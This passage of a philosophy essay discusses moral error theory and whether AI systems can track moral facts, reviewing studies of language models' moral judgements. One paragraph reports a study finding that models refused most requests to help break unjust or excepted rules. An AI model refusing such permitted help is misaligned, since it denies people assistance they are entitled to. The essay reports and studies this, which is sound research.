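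The comparison rests on more than how strongly we feel about each claim. (N) is a controversial theory about when properties are identical, and it faces apparent counterexamples, such as Parfit's two properties of the number two. Nothing similar counts against the claim that rape is wrong. It is sometimes unclear whether someone consented, but Stratton-Lake points out that people then disagree about whether the act was rape, not about whether rape is wrong.

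Streumer will say that we are less confident of (N) only because it helps to support a theory that we can't believe. In *Response to Jackson, Stratton-Lake, and Schroeder* (2018), he argues that our inability to believe the theory should affect how we assess the arguments for it. This has some merit, since people who find a conclusion unacceptable often judge its premises more harshly, and someone who can't accept a conclusion at all may look for faults until she finds one.

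But (N) is not itself unbelievable. Streumer believes it, and Jackson came close to accepting it without being an error theorist. The doubts about even primes and square roots also don't involve morality, so someone could have them without knowing what (N) is supposed to prove. In his review, Koons adds that Streumer needs evidence that his explanation of our confidence is the actual one, not just a possible one, and that the truth of the moral claim is not the explanation.

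Hyun and Sampson argue that our inability to believe the error theory can't be the whole explanation, since a theory could seem clearly true to people who were unable to believe it. They give the comparison of a moral error theorist who shares everyone's sense that torture is wrong but does not believe that it is. Streumer can reply that our inability to believe the theory is at least part of the explanation, but that would leave room for the truth of the moral claim to be another part.

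An error theorist has a better reply, which does not depend on unbelievability. She can say that evolution and upbringing would have made us confident that rape is wrong whether or not anything is wrong. If we would be just as confident either way, our confidence is no evidence that we are right. This is a claim about probabilities, so she can make it without claiming that we ought to give up the belief.

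This reply is serious, but it applies to much more than morality. Our confidence in (N) comes from philosophical reflection on examples, and it is at least as doubtful that we would lack it if (N) were false. A realist can also say that she does not infer that rape is wrong from her confidence that it is. She starts from that claim, as Streumer starts from (N). An error theorist may point out that people were once equally sure that the earth stood still. But astronomers overturned that belief with the help of detailed observations, while (N) is supported mainly by a view about what properties are.

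The Moorean reply works less well as a reason to reject (N) in particular. Streumer's argument needs four main premises, which are that a descriptive predicate is necessarily coextensive with "is wrong", that (N) is true, that wrongness is not a descriptive property, and that moral judgements ascribe properties. Suppose someone is 99 per cent sure that rape is wrong, understanding this claim as the error theorist does. The four premises together imply that this claim is false, so she can be at most 1 per cent sure that all four are true. The probabilities she assigns to each premise being false must then add up to at least 0.99, so she must think at least one premise has roughly a one in four chance, or more, of being false.

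Her confidence about rape does not determine which premise this is. Stratton-Lake chooses (N), which makes sense for a non-reductive realist who has already granted the rest. A reductive realist with the same confidence will instead doubt the premise that wrongness is not descriptive. A non-cognitivist can keep condemning rape and accept (N), because she denies that the condemnation ascribes a property. To choose among these replies, we have to return to the arguments about properties and predicates.

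## Whether an AI system could track moral facts

Suppose Maya asks an AI system whether she should take the book back to Tom. However she words the question, the system answers yes if Tom owns the book and no if he stole it from a library. If these answers are correct, the system tracks whether she should return it to him. In general, a system tracks a fact when its judgements are correct and would change if the fact changed. A "judgement" is any answer that can be correct or incorrect, so the definition leaves open whether the system has beliefs or experiences.

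Tracking usually has a limited range. A kitchen thermometer tracks the temperature of a roast but not of a blast furnace, and a system might track what people should do about borrowed books but not what they should do in a war. Moral facts supervene on descriptive facts, so a moral fact can't change unless a descriptive fact does. To test whether a system's answer would change with the moral fact, we therefore have to change a descriptive fact that matters morally, such as who owns the book.

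### Agreement and motive

A system that has learned to predict what people say about acts like Maya's tracks people's opinions. If people are usually right, its answers will usually be right too, but they will follow opinion even where people are wrong. Suppose that people answer 90 per cent of a set of yes-or-no moral questions correctly, and that a system agrees with them on 95 per cent of the questions. The system's accuracy could be anywhere from 85 per cent, if it disagrees with people only where they are right, to 95 per cent, if it disagrees only where they are wrong.

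Tracking moral facts also differs from acting for the right reasons. Some opponents of autonomous weapons would object to a weapon even if it attacked only legitimate targets. They compare it to a soldier who keeps to the laws of war but fights because he hates the enemy's race. His actions may be permissible, but he doesn't do them for the reasons that make them permissible. On this view, a machine can't act for reasons at all, because acting for a reason requires an attitude such as believing that something counts in favour of an act.

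Even if that is true, a machine could still track moral facts, just as the soldier can tell combatants from civilians despite his hatred. The objection also seems to apply to driverless cars, which may have to swerve towards one person or another. Few people would refuse a safer car because it had no motives. Philosophers who raise the objection against weapons accept that other considerations could outweigh it, such as the weapons making far fewer mistakes than soldiers.

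AI Impacts' *Machines and Moral Judgment* argues that a machine that is both generally intelligent and good must make its own moral judgements. The paper takes these judgements to be about what is right or good in a non-reductive sense. This requires more than tracking moral facts, because a program that sorted acts into two groups could track rightness without having any thoughts about rightness, reductive or otherwise.

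### What there would be to track

If the error theory is true, a system is mistaken whenever it calls an act right. It would be correct to deny that anything has the property of being right or wrong, but such denials would not be useful as moral advice. Designers could still build a system that tracks what people condemn, what they want or what causes them pain, though if the error theory covers all normative claims, it is false that they ought to build it.

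A non-cognitivist can want an AI system whose verdicts change when the facts she cares about change, but she won't describe the system as detecting a property of rightness.

For a reductive realist, the system has to track a descriptive property, and the difficulty depends on which one. If rightness is maximising happiness, the system has to predict how acts will affect people's happiness, which is hard in the way that other predictions are. If reasons depend on desires, as Schroeder proposed, a system that advises Ronnie and Bradley about the party has to find out which of them likes dancing. On Jackson and Pettit's view, rightness is whatever plays a certain role in mature folk morality, so people's present opinions are only evidence of what is right, and a system that learned today's prejudices would get some cases wrong.

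Agreement with people matters most if rightness is the property of producing a certain response in them, as a reductive version of restricted particularism might say. A system could then track rightness by predicting that response, but it would have to predict how people would respond in the relevant conditions, such as when they know all the facts, rather than how they respond to a hasty survey.

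Non-reductive realists can appeal to supervenience to explain how a machine that receives only text and images could track rightness. Acts can't differ in rightness if the complete descriptions of the acts and their worlds are the same, so each complete description has exactly one correct verdict. If a system gives the correct verdict in every situation it meets, its output changes whenever a descriptive difference between those situations changes the verdict. It doesn't need to detect rightness separately from the facts on which rightness depends.

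So the two kinds of realist can agree about what a system must do to be right, but they disagree about whether the property it tracks is one of the descriptive properties it responds to.

Being right in this way may not be enough for knowledge. Suppose engineers write ten moral theories on slips of paper, draw one at random and build it into a system, and it happens to be the true one. If basic moral principles are the same in every possible world, as Bader thinks realists should say, this theory could not have been false. The system's verdicts are correct and change exactly when they should, so it tracks moral facts. But the engineers were lucky, because if they had drawn another slip, the system would have reached false verdicts in the same way.

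The definition of tracking does not account for this luck because it depends on what would happen if the facts were different, not on what would happen if the training had gone differently. The definition works well for contingent facts, such as whether Tom owns the book. But it cannot test whether a system has the right basic principles if those principles could not have been different.

Training on human judgements replaces the random draw with people's opinions, which helps only if those opinions are connected with what is right. If the error theorist's appeal to evolution and upbringing undermines the claim that we have moral knowledge, it also undermines the claim that a system that learned from us has it. If people have moral knowledge, a system might get it from them as a student does from a teacher, but only if the system can have beliefs.

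### Whether anyone could program morality

Holism may seem to make it impossible to build an AI system that tracks moral facts. Berker reports that many critics of the search for a single supreme moral principle think nobody could, even in principle, program morality into a computer. They deny that any algorithm could mechanically produce the correct moral verdict. In their view, people need moral wisdom, which is sensitivity to the relevant considerations in a case and the ability to judge what to do in light of them. Particularists think we need such judgement even to decide which considerations are relevant.

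This is a good objection to one kind of program. Suppose a programmer gives each feature of an act a fixed weight, adds up the weights of the features that are present, and accepts the act if the total reaches some threshold. In the earlier example of the game of bluff, a statement was acceptable if it was false (A) and made during the game (B), or neither, and unacceptable otherwise. Let a and b be the weights of A and B, and let t be the threshold. The four cases require that:

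1. An ordinary true statement is acceptable: 0 ≥ t.
2. An ordinary falsehood is unacceptable: a < t.
3. A true statement in the game is unacceptable: b < t.
4. A falsehood in the game is acceptable: a + b ≥ t.

Adding the second and third inequalities gives a + b < 2t. The first inequality means that t is zero or negative, so 2t ≤ t. Therefore a + b < t, which contradicts the fourth inequality, so no choice of weights and threshold gives all four verdicts. Accepting low totals instead of high ones doesn't help, because that only reverses the signs.

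The earlier formula for the game, 1 − A − B + 2AB, works because it includes a term for the combination of A and B. A neural network can learn such a term without anyone writing it by hand. The network is a program made of many simple connected units, and it learns by adjusting the strengths of the connections. A unit that outputs A + B − 1 when that number is positive, and 0 otherwise, has the same value as AB in all four cases. The proof therefore rules out a list of fixed weights, but not a program that can learn how features interact.

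Simple addition can handle some holistic reasons. For the more realistic rule, which condemns only falsehood outside the game, the score B − A with a threshold of 0 gives the correct verdict in all four cases. But this score counts the game in favour of whatever a player says. Suppose that revealing a friend's secret is unacceptable in any context, and that the program has learned from ordinary conversations to give it a weight of −1. If a player truthfully reveals a secret during the game, the total is 1 − 1 = 0, and the program accepts the act. A heavier weight would correct this mistake. The score AB − A would avoid it, because the game has no weight of its own.

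Particularists may answer that a few interaction terms won't be enough, because no finite formula captures morality. A trained network is finite, so if they are right, no network gives the correct verdict in every possible situation. But the same is true of people, if the brain is a finite mechanism. Particularists who think wise people usually judge correctly in the situations they face have not yet given a reason to think a network couldn't do the same.

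Some philosophers have thought that neural networks support a view of this kind. *Mind, morals, and reasons* (1996) used research on these networks to argue that moral knowledge can be general without consisting of exceptionless rules. *Rules* adds that a living creature would need a vast number of rules, and that none could pick out the relevant ones and apply them in real time. It looks to neural networks for another account of how moral knowledge works. Dancy has suggested that neural networks can help us understand how people classify situations in a way that fits his particularism.

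*Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* uses small networks that classify moral cases to question Dancy's suggestion. It considers whether there are "surveyable" standards behind our comparisons of cases, meaning standards of limited length and complexity. A network that has learned the four verdicts in the game of bluff stores only the strengths of its connections and no sentence about falsehood or games, yet one short principle describes everything it does. So learning without explicit rules is not evidence that no rule fits a system's verdicts.

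### From known cases to new ones

A system that gives the correct verdict in every case it has learned may still be wrong about the next one. Suppose it has learned the verdicts on an ordinary true statement, an ordinary falsehood and a falsehood in the game. Both rules for the game fit these three cases, but telling the truth in the game is wrong under one rule and permissible under the other. The system cannot determine which rule is correct from what it has learned.

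The same problem arises on a larger scale with twenty yes-or-no features, which can combine in 2²⁰ ways, or more than a million. For any combination missing from the system's known cases, each rule that fits those cases can be paired with another that differs only in its verdict on that combination. So exactly half of the rules that fit the known cases classify the new act as acceptable. To do better than guess, the system must favour some rules over others, for example simpler ones. That preference will help only if morality has the kind of pattern it favours.

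People also have to judge new cases, and according to the argument from learning, their success is evidence that right acts share a pattern. If so, a machine might learn the pattern too. But if McDowell is right that people succeed because they share a form of life, it is unclear whether a machine could succeed by learning about that form of life from human writing, without taking part in it.

Holism also makes it hard to know what to tell a system. If Maya writes only that she borrowed the book from Tom and asks whether to return it to him, neither yes nor no is correct both if he owns the book and if he stole it. An atomist might give her a list of facts to include, but a holist expects that some unlisted fact could disable her reason to return it. A good adviser would ask whether Tom has a right to the book, or say that the answer depends on that.

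*Can Machines Learn Morality?*, the 2021 paper on the Delphi experiment, reported a well-known attempt to teach everyday morality to a language model, a system that learns to produce text from large amounts of writing. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) describe the project's Norm Bank as a crowdsourced collection of moral judgements about everyday situations. A model that gives the Norm Bank's verdict on a new situation has predicted a human judgement, which may or may not be correct.

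### Changing only the wording

An experiment on tracking should check that a system's verdict stays the same when only irrelevant things change and changes as it should when relevant facts do. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) tests both with nine language models that act as agents, meaning they can operate other software. In one scenario, an agent monitors an industrial site where a chemical leak is developing. Its instructions are to wait for legal review, but an engineer asks it to enter a code that would stop the leak now.

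Libert and colleagues wrote five versions of the scenario with the same facts in different words. They combined each version with five levels of harm, from a contained leak to the poisoning of a wildlife reserve and a nearby school, and ran every combination 100 times on each model. They did the same for a sales call with a confused elderly customer and for a customer's question about a financial company's data policy.

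When the stakes were held fixed, rewording alone changed how often a model chose a given action by as much as 99 percentage points. For eight of the nine models, the largest change was more than 50 points. The models responded to changes in the stakes in a more orderly way, and in most cases their choices stayed the same or moved steadily in one direction. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, recommended an upgrade to the elderly customer in 96 per cent of runs when it cost very little, and in 2 per cent when it cost half the customer's monthly pension.

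These scenarios are dilemmas in which both choices are defensible. If both are permissible, a model that chooses differently at different times hasn't made a moral mistake, just as Maya doesn't make one by returning the book on Tuesday when she could have returned it on Monday. But the changes still show that the wording influenced the choice when no moral fact had changed.

Libert and colleagues obtained better evidence about mistakes by adding facts that settled the dilemma. In one version, the company's legal team says that its internal documents contain errors, and the customer would prefer to read the policy online. A holist could say that these facts disable the reason for answering from the documents. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sometimes still insisted on answering from them. Its score implies that it made the right choice in about 72 per cent of the settled versions of this scenario. GPT-5.4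 made the right choice every time, although it was erratic when the dilemma was unresolved.

Libert and colleagues suggest two explanations for the instability. A model may have a consistent underlying policy that the wording partly hides, or it may have no policy apart from its responses to particular wordings. If there is an underlying policy, averaging over many wordings might reveal verdicts that track something. Otherwise, the average would only summarise the model's responses to the wordings the researchers chose.

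Rewording a case without changing anything relevant can be hard. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) asked four models who was at fault in 2,939 personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. After small edits, such as a change in the weather, 7.5 per cent of the verdicts changed. This is little evidence that the models are sensitive to wording, because they also gave a different verdict in 4 to 13 per cent of cases when they judged the same text again.

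Changing the point of view, for example by retelling the story in the third person, changed 24.3 per cent of the verdicts. Two reviewers checked 100 of the edited stories and agreed that all of them preserved the central conflict. But people tend to describe their quarrels in their own favour, so it may be reasonable to trust a first-person account less, and some of the changed verdicts might be sensible responses to evidence.

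That explanation doesn't cover changes in the instructions. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva moved the instructions or asked for an explanation before the verdict, the two arrangements produced the same verdict only 67.6 per cent of the time. Their sample for this test had equal numbers of four kinds of verdict, including "no one at fault", which was especially unstable. Verdicts may therefore change less often with an ordinary mix of cases.

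Shaw and colleagues put short, irrelevant stories, such as a description of a foul smell, before moral questions instead of rewording the case. In one small model, Llama 3.2, unpleasant stories reduced the probability of choosing the morally better action by more than 30 per cent on average, even in clear cases such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run. The stories affected GPT-4.1 much less, and several tests found no significant effect.

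### Noticing reasons and acting on them

In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026) reached a more optimistic conclusion by asking a different question. They gave eight models 1,000 short cases, with and without irrelevant stories, details or chat histories, and asked for a list of the morally relevant features. A program then scored how similar the lists were in meaning, with a maximum score of 1. Lists for the same case averaged between 0.80 and 0.86, while lists for unrelated cases scored between 0.57 and 0.69. The lists often changed in length but kept mostly the same content.

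Kilov and colleagues point out that a model could also pass this test by producing the same generic list every time. Their result is compatible with unstable verdicts, because identifying reasons and combining them are different tasks on the three-level picture. Three models, including GPT-5.4, were in both this study and the one by Libert and colleagues. Perhaps they identify the same reasons each time and weigh them differently, but the studies used different cases, so this is only a possibility.

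A model can also notice that a reason has lost its force without changing what it does. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) found that models declined 75.4 per cent of requests for help with breaking rules that were unjust, illegitimate or subject to a justified exception, although they discussed what was wrong with applying the rule in 57.5 per cent of cases. However, refusing to help is not the same as judging that the user ought to obey, since a company may have other reasons to keep its models out of such matters.

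### Changing morally relevant facts

*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) examines how LLMs' moral judgments change when the context of a dilemma changes. In one dilemma, the only way to save hostages is to kill the leader of the gang that kidnapped them. The researchers could spell out the good consequences of killing him, describe the hostages' suffering vividly or make the hostages the decision-maker's family. They used 302 dilemmas, though not every dilemma had all three variations. Almost all of the 22 models became more likely to break the relevant moral rule, usually by 5 to 15 percentage points.

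They also surveyed 132 people about 20 of the dilemmas. People's answers shifted most when the victims were family, by 12.2 percentage points, and least when the question spelled out the consequences, by 8.3 points. Most models' answers shifted most when the consequences were spelled out. A model's agreement with people on the original dilemmas did not predict whether its answers would shift as theirs did. One model, OpenHermes, agreed with people on only 35 per cent of the originals, but when the suffering was described vividly, its shifts correlated fairly well with theirs across the dilemmas, at 0.61.

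This comparison shows how closely models resemble people, but not which of them is right. Because the variations didn't change the outcomes, a utilitarian will say that a vivid description of the same suffering should make no difference, and that relatives' lives matter no more than strangers'. Many other people think we are permitted to do more for our families. If the utilitarian is right, a model whose judgments shifted exactly as they did for the people in the survey would be making the same mistake.

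Test cases can also make the relevant facts too easy to find. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) observes that test writers leave out distracting details and use words such as "steal", "lie" and "save", which immediately show what is at stake. A model that reads "Tom stole the book" doesn't have to work out whether Tom is entitled to it. It would have to if the text mentioned only that the book had a library stamp and that the library had no record of lending it.

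*Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) looks for a similar dependence on words inside 14 models. It examines "features", which are patterns of internal activity that respond to particular kinds of input, and compares moral material with material about other norms, such as etiquette and prudence. Features at the end of the prompt separated moral material from the other kinds more sharply than they separated those kinds from one another, but only when the prompt contained a moral cue. Some features responded to words such as "stealing" and "torture", a few to abstract moral ideas, and many to punctuation and common function words. A model that relied on such cues could do well on the usual test cases and fail when someone described a theft without using a word like "stealing".

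### Where the correct answers come from

Researchers measure how often a system's verdicts are correct by comparing them with verdicts supplied by people. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar say in *Beyond Verdicts* that existing tests focus mainly on whether models can match human judgements. Tests that score the reasoning instead of the verdict also depend on people. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, discuss one of the most ambitious attempts to score reasoning, which relies on human-written scoring guides for 1,000 cases. A high score on such a test means that a model reasons as the people who wrote the guides think it should.

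Tests that change only the wording avoid part of this problem. If a model calls the same act right in one version and wrong in another, we know that at least one verdict is mistaken, even if we do not know which. But consistency does not show that a model tracks moral facts, since a model that calls every act right is also consistent.

An AI system's agreement with people is good evidence that it is correct about some acts, such as torturing children for fun, unless the error theory is true. In disputed cases, agreement is much weaker evidence. Suppose a system says that Maya should return the book even though Tom stole it, and most people disagree. The system may have missed that the theft disables her reason to return it, or people may have overlooked that the loan still counts for something. We can't determine which from the system's record of agreement with human judgements. We would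 have to consider the reasons in the case, as we would if another person disagreed with us.
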